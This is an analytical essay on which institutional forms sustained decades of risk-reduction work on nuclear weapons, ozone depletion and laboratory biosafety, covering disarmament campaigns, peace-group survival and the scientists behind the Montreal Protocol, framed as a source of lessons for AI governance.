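# Institutional forms that have sustained long-horizon risk reduction work: nuclear arms control, ozone protection, biosafety and their lessons for AI

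## The question, the three risks and the tests of success

Nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and laboratory work on dangerous organisms create dangers that outlast the people who first notice them. Protest movements, scientific societies, university departments, government agencies, expert committees and treaty secretariats have worked on these dangers, in some cases since the 1940s. Some of these bodies are still working, while others closed, lost their experts or kept producing reports that nobody in power read. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) are now setting up similar organisations. The practical question is which kinds of organisation kept up useful work for decades, what kept them going, and whether any of those lessons apply to AI.

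### Why slow risks are hard on institutions

The political scientist Thomas Hale calls a problem "long" when its causes and effects span more than one human generation. In an interview with Maertens (2024), *Governing long problems*, Hale gave three reasons why politics handles such problems badly. First, many of the people who will suffer are not alive yet, so they cannot vote or lobby, and they depend on the living to guess what they would want ("shadow interests"). Second, an institution has to be hard to change to have any effect, but this also makes it fall behind as the problem develops ("institutional lag"). Hale's example is the UN climate regime, which has never updated its 1992 definition of an industrialised country. Third, action has to come before the harm, when the evidence is weakest and few people care, which suits anyone who would rather do nothing (the "early action paradox").

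Hale writes mainly about climate change, and his account fits the three cases here unevenly. It fits ozone protection well, because ozone-destroying gases stay in the air for decades. A laboratory accident can cause harm within days, but preventing one is long-term work because the same precautions are needed every working day for as long as the laboratory is open.

Ordinary institutions plan over much shorter periods. An American presidential term lasts four years, a research grant commonly three to five, and a working life perhaps forty. A graduate student who was 25 when the first warning about the ozone layer appeared in 1974 is now 77, and the ozone layer has still not recovered. Any institution that intends to finish such work must replace its whole staff at least once and persuade successive governments that did not create it to keep funding it.

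Public attention fades even sooner. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public first overlooks a problem, then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, then realises what progress would require and loses interest, until the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. Peters and Hogwood tested this idea on the US federal government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and compared them with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In eleven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or the decade after.

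Their more useful finding is that activity in five policy areas, including defence and international affairs, averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Decades are a coarse unit, and a reorganisation does not necessarily lead to good work. Still, the pattern suggests that a burst of alarm matters mostly because it leaves behind agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct" when interest fades.

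Success in this work is also hard to see. People "see nothing when reliability is accomplished", as the organisational theorist Karl Weick put it (quoted in the blog post *can safety be defined as reliability*), so they assume it is easier to achieve than it is. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster. On average they did not respond to preparedness spending, although the paper estimates that each dollar of it prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of that within a single election cycle. Two likely reasons are that nobody can observe how bad a flood would have been without the flood protection, and that the benefit may arrive years after the president who funded it has left office.

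The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* is more hopeful. It draws on 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor to argue that voters do want money spent on preparedness and that legislators have misjudged them. Even if this is right, legislators who believe that prevention wins no votes will still act on that belief.

### The three risks

The nuclear danger dates from 1945, when the United States built the first atomic bombs and dropped two of them on Japan. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and in 1968 they opened for signature the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Historians have not settled how much of this is due to arms control, fear of retaliation or luck, and perhaps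 they cannot, since there is only one history to study. The danger has no end date, because the knowledge of how to build warheads remains even after states dismantle them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls these chemicals, in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. Production of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98 per cent over the following decades, according to *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva organisation for science diplomacy.

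Ozone recovery is about as clear a success as the field has, but it is still hard to see in any given year. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. A year later the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), reported the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. The hole grew because an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, had enlarged the area of cold air in which ozone breaks down, not because the treaty had failed.

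Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. Estimating this achievement means comparing the measured hole with a larger one that never formed, which takes long records and good models. But *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that WMO has warned that the world is losing some of the ground stations that track the recovery.

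Laboratory biosafety, the practice of keeping dangerous organisms from infecting staff or escaping, is older than the 1970s, but it became a political matter when biologists learned to join genes from different species. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the terms on which the work could resume, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines. Success in biosafety can't be measured by counting a stockpile, as in arms control, or by the size of a hole, as in ozone protection. Many laboratories do the work, the techniques keep changing, and a rule that fits one technique may miss the next. If Hale is right about institutional lag, it should do the most damage in biosafety.

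### Seven institutional forms

An institutional form is the kind of organisation or network that carries out the work. Forms differ in who belongs to them, who pays for them, where their authority comes from and who can end them. A "sponsor" here is whoever pays for a body or gives it legal existence, and so can close it.

Four of the forms can exist without a government setting them up. A social movement is sustained collective campaigning for a political change by many people and groups, mostly outside government. An epistemic community, in Peter Haas's term, is a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, values, standards of evidence and a policy aim. This strict sense is the useful one, although Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found that most writers use the phrase loosely, for any group of experts who give policy advice. A professional society is a membership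 body for people in one occupation or science, which sets standards and speaks for them. An academic discipline is a field that reproduces itself through university posts, doctoral training and journals.

Governments create the remaining forms. A civil-service body is an agency or office of career officials. An expert advisory committee is a panel of outside experts, usually part-time, whom a government appoints to advise on decisions or review them. A treaty body is a secretariat, fund, inspectorate or expert panel that states set up under an international agreement.

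| Form | Who belongs | Who pays | Source of authority | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social movement | Anyone who joins in | Supporters, foundations | Numbers and moral appeal | Nobody by decision; supporters drift away | Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain |
| Epistemic community | Experts with shared beliefs and a policy aim | Members' employers, research grants | Recognised knowledge | Nobody by decision; it dissolves if the consensus breaks | Atmospheric scientists who pressed for CFC controls |
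| Professional society | Practitioners of one occupation or science | Dues, conferences, journals | Standing in the occupation | Its members, or insolvency | ABSA International, for biosafety professionals |
| Academic discipline | Researchers, teachers, doctoral students | Universities, research funders | Peer review and degrees | Universities and funders, post by post | Atmospheric chemistry |
| Civil-service body | Career officials | Taxpayers, through the budget | Statute or executive order | Legislature or executive | US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
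| Expert advisory committee | Outside experts whom officials appoint | The host agency | A government charter | The host agency, its superiors or the legislature | NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee |
| Treaty body | International staff or experts | Member states | The treaty | Member states, by agreement or by not paying | Ozone Secretariat |

An institution can be hard to close and still be weak. No minister can abolish a protest movement, for example, but the movement may fall apart in years without protests because it has no guaranteed money to pay staff.

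One person can belong to several forms at once, and the most useful people often do. The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel reviews the state of the ozone layer for the treaty's members. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists four co-chairs: Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda, David Fahey of NOAA's Chemical Sciences Laboratory and Kenneth Jucks of NASA headquarters. Fahey works in a civil-service body, helps to run a treaty body and practises an academic discipline. Staff from NOAA's laboratories also serve the assessment as co-authors, reviewers and editors. This is a cheap way to run a treaty panel, but a budget cut in Washington could remove people the panel relies on without any vote among the treaty's members.

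### Three tests, over twenty years

A form counts as having worked if its bodies kept their expertise, independence and influence for at least twenty years. That is long enough to span at least three American presidents and for much of the founding staff to leave. A body that kept all three qualities for only ten years does not pass, though that decade is still evidence of what the form can do.

An institution has expertise if its staff can do the technical work and train their successors. The evidence is a second generation of staff who joined after the founding and can check a calculation or inspect a laboratory without the founders' help. An office that buys all its analysis from outside fails this test, however good the analysis is.

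A body is independent if it can contradict its sponsor and survive. This can be tested only when the two have disagreed in public. If they never have, the sponsor may have been right every time or the body may have been timid, and we cannot tell from the record which. Haas told GESDA that government-appointed experts, unlike epistemic communities, "tend to offer the advice that policymakers want". Haas has a theory to defend, but the criticism is a fair one to put to any advisory committee.

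The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics failed the test, which requires an institution to contradict powerful people and survive doing so. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, recounts that the bureau annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and angered southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation was also a standing enemy. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and handed its functions to two other agencies.

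Influence means that an outsider can trace a particular decision to the body. Good evidence would be a regulation that copies a committee's text, or a minister's papers that give its advice as the reason for a change of policy. It is not enough that the body asked for something that later happened, though this is especially easy to mistake for influence with mass movements. Influence over a decision also does not prove that the decision made anyone safer, and when a problem is easy to solve, every organisation that worked on it can look more effective than it was.

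### When the organisation and its function part ways

Benson's reorganisation abolished a bureau, but much of its work continued elsewhere. This is common. Lewis notes that when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. In the same year's cuts, the Bureau of Mines lost its name, its staff and most of its functions, whereas most of the people and tasks of the National Biological Service moved to the US Geological Survey. Both agencies would appear on a list of closures, but only the Bureau of Mines is a clear loss for risk reduction.

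Peters and Hogwood name three possible outcomes: maintenance, when an organisation continues with the same task; termination, when it ends and nothing replaces it; and succession, when a new organisation takes up a similar problem or serves the same people. They also point out that an organisation can stay intact while its policy is transformed. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, changed its approach to environmental questions considerably with little change in its structure. So a body can keep its name and budget for fifty years but stop doing the work that made it valuable.

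Good performance does not make an institution last longer either. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies, the partly independent units that deliver government services, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than agencies that met them. The risk of closure rose for political reasons, particularly when new ministers wanted to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had set up.

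Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from organisations that lasted, can also lead us to misread the record. Research on US government agencies provides an example. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that, of 421, only 27 had ended, which suggested that agencies rarely close. But as Lewis pointed out, an agency that began in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither year's list. Lewis instead followed agencies from their creation, starting in 1946, and found that more than half had ended by the end of 1997. This difference in method may not explain the whole gap between the two findings, because Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than others.

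The problem is probably worse for the other forms. Lewis could work from an official manual with an appendix of defunct agencies, but nobody keeps such a list of failed campaigns or of expert groups that were ignored. People mostly remember the ones that achieved something.

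## Social movements: the campaigns against nuclear weapons

The movement against nuclear weapons is useful for studying how campaigns fail because it has collapsed several times, and researchers surveyed its groups during one of the collapses. On 12 June 1982, about 750,000 people marched to Central Park in New York to call for disarmament. It was the largest protest rally in American history up to then, according to *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign. Meyer's *How to Save the World* describes a much smaller march in August 2023 on the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. The organisers' photographs show only a couple of dozen people, even though a big-budget film about Robert Oppenheimer had just come out.

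### How protest reaches policy

Experts inside and outside government usually run nuclear policy with little public involvement. In Meyer's account, this changes when the experts seriously disagree. Rival factions keep the argument among themselves as long as they expect to be heard. But a faction that is losing badly has a reason to bring in outsiders, as the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider observed of political fights in general.

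The American campaign for a nuclear freeze fits this account well. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A former CIA director, a former defence secretary and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy, were early endorsers who knew the subject thoroughly but no longer made policy.

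Forsberg's demand was simple enough to fit on a placard, so people with no training could join the debate. In March 1982 the town meeting in Cornwall, Vermont, listed the freeze on its agenda between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. Of the state's 180 towns, 159 passed freeze resolutions, although some Vermonters thought it silly or presumptuous for a small town to advise the president on foreign policy. Once that many voters have taken a position, it is risky for a politician to ignore them. Protest also helps officials who already wanted restraint, since they can tell their colleagues that a concession would be popular.

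The loss may be smaller than the size of the crowds suggests, though. In one New York Times/CBS poll, 72 per cent supported a freeze, but about as many opposed it when the question supposed that it would lock in a Soviet advantage.

### Four waves of protest

The first wave began soon after Hiroshima. Scientists who had built the bomb formed an association to lobby politicians and educate the public, while a separate campaign for world government recruited tens of thousands of Americans. Both wanted international control of atomic energy, but failed to get it because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. The scientists usually get credit for a narrower result, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the American programme under a civilian commission instead of the army. Meyer writes that the wave ended within a few years, as people in the West came to fear the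 Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

Radioactive fallout from weapons tests set off the next campaign. In 1957 American peace leaders founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which they planned as a lobbying group with a little local outreach. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, found that supporters set up 175 local chapters, far more than the founders expected. The chapters had roughly 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers, though the article elsewhere gives 3,000 to 4,000. A smaller group, the Committee for Nonviolent Action, sailed ships into the Pacific test sites.

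The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in Britain in 1958, wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons. The American groups wanted an end to testing, and they partly succeeded. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited all tests except those underground, but the number of tests then went up.

The 1980s wave was much bigger. NATO had decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in Western Europe, the SALT II arms treaty had failed in Washington, and the Reagan administration talked about being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Kleidman counts 1,800 local chapters of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, with 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers. In California, organisers collected more than 700,000 signatures to put the freeze on the ballot. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the new missiles.

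The European campaign did not stop NATO from installing the missiles, which it began doing in late 1983. That same year, the American campaign got a freeze resolution through the House of Representatives, but it was not binding, and Reagan won re-election in 1984. Admirers credit this wave of protest with getting Reagan to stop talking about winning a nuclear war and return to arms negotiations. Some also credit it with the 1987 treaty under which the two superpowers scrapped the whole class of missiles that the Europeans had marched against.

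The most recent wave relied less on mass protest and more on diplomacy. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, launched in 2007, is a coalition of several hundred organisations in about a hundred countries. It demanded a treaty banning nuclear weapons and worked with governments that already opposed them. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt such a treaty, though none of the nuclear-armed states had taken part in the negotiations. The campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

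This is the only wave whose main demand became international law in full, largely because the campaigners took it to governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up. The treaty has not yet led to the elimination of any warheads, but it may still make nuclear weapons less legitimate over time, as the campaigners expected.

### Why support drains away

Downs's attention cycle is one explanation for the collapses, but Meyer thinks it leaves out what governments do. In his account, concessions weaken the movements that win them, because people stop marching when officials appear to be handling the problem, even if they have not solved it.

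The test-ban campaign is good evidence for this view. The treaty took fallout out of the air, and fallout was the part of the danger that ordinary people could picture, in their children's milk. According to Kleidman, donations to SANE then almost stopped, although the arms race continued. Similarly, the Christian Science Monitor's *Finding the Next Frontier of Peace* reported that public support for American peace organisations dropped steadily after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Washington in 1987. The Freeze is a harder case, because it shrank after an election defeat as well as after Reagan softened his language.

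Concessions also split coalitions. At the Freeze's planning conference in March 1981, some activists wanted a freeze for its own sake, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as the first step in a wider attack on militarism. They could campaign together under one slogan while the government refused everything, but after a partial success, some of them had what they wanted.

This problem is most acute for movements against a particular war. Lieberfeld notes in *What Makes an Effective Antiwar Movement?* that they usually dissolve or go quiet once the war ends, while pacifist groups and peace churches carry on because their aims do not depend on one event. Kleidman describes a similar core in the United States, where a few organisations with paid staff and a small number of volunteers have kept the peace movement going since the First World War. These organisations have launched three mass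 campaigns in peacetime, which lasted between two and seven years.

### Which groups died after the Cold War

According to *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014), discussion of how movements demobilise rests on "little systematic scholarship". One exception is a survey by Colwell and Bond, who questioned American peace organisations in 1988 and again in 1992, before and after the Berlin Wall opened and the Soviet Union dissolved. The sociologists Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used both rounds in a 1995 study of which groups had closed.

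Edwards and Marullo found that among small local organisations, moderately professionalised groups were more likely to disband than groups run entirely by volunteers, although they had expected paid staff to protect a group (reported in Kim, 2012, *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality*). A likely reason is that salaries must be paid every month whether or not anybody is worried about nuclear war, while a volunteer group can meet in someone's kitchen twice a year until people become worried again.

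A group's origins may matter too. Edwards and Marullo argued that new organisations survive for a while on an initial stock of money and enthusiasm, and that those which grow out of an existing organisation tend to start with a larger stock.

Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996), working from the same surveys, found that the surviving peace groups shifted their message from the Soviet–American arms race to broader questions of war and foreign policy. This was sensible, since donors and members had stopped worrying about a superpower war, although nine countries still have about 12,000 nuclear weapons today. Because of this shift, a count of surviving organisations overstates how much work on nuclear weapons survived.

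### Whether paid staff make a campaign last

Many people assume that a movement lasts longer once it has paid staff. Kleidman examined a related question, how paid staff affect volunteers, by comparing the main organisations behind the three American mass campaigns. The first, the Emergency Peace Campaign, tried to keep the United States neutral as war approached in the 1930s.

| | Emergency Peace Campaign | SANE, during the test-ban campaign | Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign |
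|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1936–37 | 1957–63 | 1979–86 |
| Paid staff at peak | 200 | 12 | 25 nationally, 55 in local and state groups |
| Highest yearly budget, in 1984 dollars | Almost $2 million | $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Local chapters | Almost 1,700, mostly of one or two people | 175 | 1,800 |
| How it ended | Leaders closed it ahead of schedule, and the chapters closed too | It shrank after the treaty, but a few staff and chapters carried on | It shrank after 1984 and merged with SANE in 1987 |

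The Emergency Peace Campaign had the most staff of these campaigns and the shortest life. This is weak evidence about the effect of staff size, because its leaders never meant it to last more than two years. They were on the payroll of older peace organisations, and the pacifists among them did not want to build a rival. The comparison is better evidence about chapters. When the national offices of SANE and the Freeze declined, many local chapters stayed strong and some grew, because their members knew one another and ran their own affairs. The Emergency Peace Campaign's chapters depended on instructions from an office and had nothing to do once it closed.

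In all three campaigns, paid staff chose goals that could become popular, raised the first money and gave scattered volunteers a common plan. They also drove volunteers away. When members of Congress accused SANE of communist links, many volunteers thought its leaders' response was timid, and many of them left. Critics of the Freeze say that its staff let Democratic politicians take over leadership of the campaign. Kleidman, who was active in the Freeze, concludes that paid staff both helped and damaged volunteering, often within the same organisation.

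Kim's study has a larger sample of 177 environmental groups active in North Carolina in 2003, of which 101 had paid staff and 76 relied entirely on volunteers. By January 2010, 35 had become inactive. The hazard rate, the chance that a surviving group becomes inactive in a given year, was therefore about 3 per cent. If that rate stayed constant, slightly more than half of the groups would last another twenty years. The rate is probably higher for newly founded groups, since the sample left out any that had already folded by 2003.

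Kim found that very different factors predicted closure in groups with staff and groups without, so hiring may not have a single effect. Other studies that Kim reviews support this. Researchers found no significant link between paid staff and survival among poor people's organisations, or among women's and ethnic minority organisations. But historians of the American women's movement found that groups with professional staff survived its quiet decades well.

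Having paid staff does not in general make movements last. More plausibly, a few salaries can keep a core organisation going through the years when nobody is marching, provided that the money does not depend on public alarm. The Freeze's money did depend on it. Foundations and rich donors from outside the peace movement paid for the campaign's expansion, and they largely stopped after 1984.

### Did protest restrain governments?

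The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, argues that popular pressure pushed governments into arms control and helped keep them from using nuclear weapons. Meyer argues more cautiously that the movements won "modest" victories through extraordinary effort and always asked for much more than they got. Sceptics instead credit leaders, the cost of the arms race or changes inside the Soviet Union.

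The test ban is probably the best evidence that the movement influenced policy, because a campaigner dealt directly with the leaders who made the decision. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped to found SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963, and then organised public support for ratifying the treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders badly, and might have been enough by itself to produce the treaty. The protests also did not settle the main technical dispute, which was over the number of inspections each year. The Americans insisted on seven and the Soviets would accept only three. The treaty avoided the issue by leaving out underground tests.

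There is good evidence that the campaigns of the 1980s influenced what governments said, but weaker evidence that they influenced weapons policy. Reagan's language changed while the Freeze was at its height, and his administration returned to negotiations, but military spending kept rising and the missiles still went to Europe. Meyer goes further and argues that the revival of arms control gave Gorbachev room to pursue the reforms that ended the Cold War. This argument depends on several causal steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. Forsberg, quoted by ZNetwork, thought it "likely" that the movement had contributed to Gorbachev's rise, but added that the most important things are too big to be sure about. Shaw (2025), in *Ending the Cold War, facing the fallout, 1987–2001*, describes the end of the Cold War as something the peace movement had fought for. But in the same account, the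 Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell as it became clear that Gorbachev would not prop them up and as their own citizens rose against them.

Timing alone cannot show whether a movement changed policy. Protest peaks when policy has moved furthest from its usual course, because large departures alarm people. Such policies often move back anyway, as money runs short or ministers change, so a movement could seem to succeed every time without having any effect.

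Memoirs are not much better, since leaders rarely admit that demonstrators changed their minds on national security. Officials do sometimes credit protesters. In December 2011, as the last American troops were leaving Iraq, the White House telephoned the activist David Cortright to say that the withdrawal would have been impossible without the antiwar movement. But the call came from the office responsible for relations with progressive groups, and giving them such credit was part of its job.

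Documents that officials wrote before they knew the outcome would be better evidence, and Soviet documents of that kind could test the claim about Gorbachev.

The Netherlands and West Germany both had enormous demonstrations against the NATO missiles. The Dutch government kept postponing its decision and never received any missiles, while West Germany took its missiles on time. So protest could delay a government that was already divided, but it was not enough to stop one with a firm majority in parliament.

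### Expertise, independence and influence

Movements are poor at building and keeping expertise. The Freeze borrowed most of its technical knowledge from groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Forsberg learned the subject at a research institute in Stockholm, where she had started as a typist. Some of the core organisations lasted long enough to replace their founders. SANE and the Freeze merged, and the combined group, which took the name Peace Action in 1993, still exists. But most of the tens of thousands of volunteers who learned about missiles and treaties in the early 1980s left the movement, and the next campaign had to teach new ones.

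The campaigns do much better on independence. SANE and the Freeze both publicly opposed their own government's policy for years. Donors had more influence over them. Harold Willens, a millionaire who brought money and media consultants to the California freeze campaign, got organisers to delete a passage about moving weapons money to social programmes, because polls had suggested that the passage might lose them close to 10 per cent of voters. The deletion may well have helped the measure pass, but it also shows how far a rich supporter could change what a movement asked for.

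The nuclear campaigns fall furthest short of the twenty-year standard in their influence. They probably changed some important decisions, but each did so for a few years at most, and none could make a government keep its word after the protests ended. Their more lasting effect may have been the institutions that governments created in response. Meyer considers the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress set up in 1961, partly a response to this kind of political pressure. The agency stayed open until 1999, while SANE had shrunk to a fraction of its former size within a few years of the test-ban treaty.

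## Epistemic communities: the scientists behind ozone protection and nuclear arms control

Mass campaigns usually borrow their technical arguments from experts, but some experts prefer to take those arguments to governments themselves. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of *International Organization*, proposed a theory of when this works. Members of an epistemic community share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim, and the ozone scientists shared all four. They wanted to protect people and the environment from extra ultraviolet light, believed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, trusted measurements of the atmosphere and computer models of its chemistry, and sought to restrict CFCs.

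Members can come from several professions, including the social sciences, and they don't have to meet formally. There are usually not many of them.

### What sets an epistemic community apart

Several groups tried to influence the international rules on whaling. Cetologists, the scientists who study whales, wanted to base catches on the size of whale stocks. Whaling industry managers wanted to protect their business, and environmental campaigners wanted to protect whales. Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by how each would react if new findings undermined its causal beliefs. The epistemic community should withdraw from the debate, while the interest group would carry on with other arguments. For example, a survey showing that a species was plentiful could lead a cetologist to recommend a larger catch, but it would not persuade someone who thinks killing whales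 is wrong.

An academic discipline is too broad to be an epistemic community. Economists share methods and training, but not a view of what policy should achieve. A group within a discipline can qualify, and Haas gives the example of the Keynesians, who want governments to use public spending to prevent slumps. Scientists who work with an epistemic community are not always members of it. In the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists worked with an ecological epistemic community and shared some of its concerns, but not all of its beliefs.

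According to Haas, bureaucracies mostly protect their missions and budgets. He expects members of an epistemic community who work in one to follow the evidence even when a superior would prefer different advice. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Koop was one official and not a community, but he behaved as Haas expects members to behave.

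The definition is clear but hard to apply, because no one can see whether a group would give up its theory until evidence counts against that theory.

### How experts' beliefs become policy

Haas's account begins with officials who do not know what is in their country's interest. A government has a fair idea of its interests in an ordinary trade dispute, but when the ozone layer is threatened, it may not know how large the danger is, who would suffer or how much depends on what other countries do. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, so it often takes a crisis to make them ask for help. Scientists sometimes cause that crisis by publishing an alarming result.

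The experts then interpret the data for the officials, explaining what causes the problem, how it connects to other problems and what each response would probably do. In the process they rule out some options as unworkable, so the officials choose from a shorter list.

Governments can easily ignore advice alone, so a community has much more influence when its members take jobs in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, or join the delegations that negotiate treaties. In these posts they write the briefing papers and draft the proposals. If enough of them hold such posts, their view becomes the government's starting point, and diplomats press it on other governments. A treaty or agency built on that view can keep countries cooperating after the original crisis has passed.

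Officials may have less innocent reasons for calling in experts, such as justifying a decision they have already made or having someone to blame if it fails. Haas accepts this, but argues that experts whom officials bring in for these reasons can still push policy further than the officials intended. His theory is about influence, and he does not claim that influential experts are right.

### Ozone from the first hypothesis to the treaty

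In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, were studying the possible effects of emissions from NASA rockets. Benedick (2005) recounts in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. Scientists thought that very little free chlorine existed at that height, but a year later Molina and Rowland found a source for it in CFCs. These do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift slowly upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

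American newspapers and television covered the story, and environmental groups demanded a ban. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, claimed that the science did not warrant action, according to a timeline from Duke University. In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick said that the decisions of millions of shoppers between 1976 and 1978 led to the collapse of the American market for CFC spray cans before any government regulation. The federal government banned most CFC propellants in 1978.

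The scientists clearly started this process, but it does not follow Haas's sequence very closely. Much of the pressure came through news coverage and shoppers' choices, and sales of CFC spray cans were already falling before the ban. Spray cans were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Refrigerators and air conditioners kept using them because there was no ready alternative.

Progress then slowed, partly because the forecasts kept changing and partly because there were too many reports. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. Robert Watson, a British scientist at NASA, noticed in the early 1980s that six assessments were in circulation and that industry was concentrating on where they disagreed. He persuaded the researchers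 to write a single assessment together. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it for more than a year, and it came out in 1986 in three volumes totalling nearly 1,100 pages.

In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers automatically rejected measurements so far below model predictions.

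The ozone hole therefore shocked experts as well as officials. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visible effect, and then the ozone collapsed. None of the models had predicted such a threshold. During the treaty negotiations, most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down.

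By then, people who favoured controls held important posts. The table draws on the list of Haas's community in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*.

| Person | Post | Part in the ozone case |
|---|---|---|
| Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland | University of California, Irvine | Proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone |
| Richard Stolarski | NASA's Goddard laboratory, after Michigan | Helped to identify the chlorine reaction |
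| Robert Watson | NASA | Brought the rival assessments together |
| Joseph Farman | British Antarctic Survey | Reported the Antarctic losses in 1985 |
| Lee Thomas | Head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Pressed for controls within the Reagan administration |
| Richard Benedick | US State Department | Chief American negotiator |
| Mostafa Tolba | Head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Ran the international talks |

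In November 1986 the State Department proposed a freeze on CFCs followed by deep cuts. The main opponent was the European Community, which relied heavily on data from its own chemical companies. Benedick's team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. In Washington, officials hostile to environmental regulation tried to have Benedick replaced. In the spring of 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to compare their projections under different control plans, which gave the negotiators a common set of figures. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

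### How much the scientists changed

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) used more than 35 interviews, along with UNEP and State Department files, to trace the community's influence. He credits it above all with changing the policies of the US government and DuPont. Because both were so large, they altered the choices facing every other government and manufacturer when they changed position. Haas also argues that the community affected how soon the controls came and how strict they were.

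Haas's community consists of atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers", including Thomas and Benedick, who helped to make American policy. This weakens the claim about the United States, because if they are members, the community influenced that policy almost by definition. It would be more interesting to show that the chemists persuaded the officials, but that would require evidence of what each official believed before meeting the chemists.

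DuPont is better evidence, because its opinion changed against its apparent interest. In 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit, but on 4 March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that CFCs were to blame for the ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing is hard to explain without the science. However, Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees the treaty as a clear case of business influence, and the prospect of selling substitutes may have made DuPont easier to convince.

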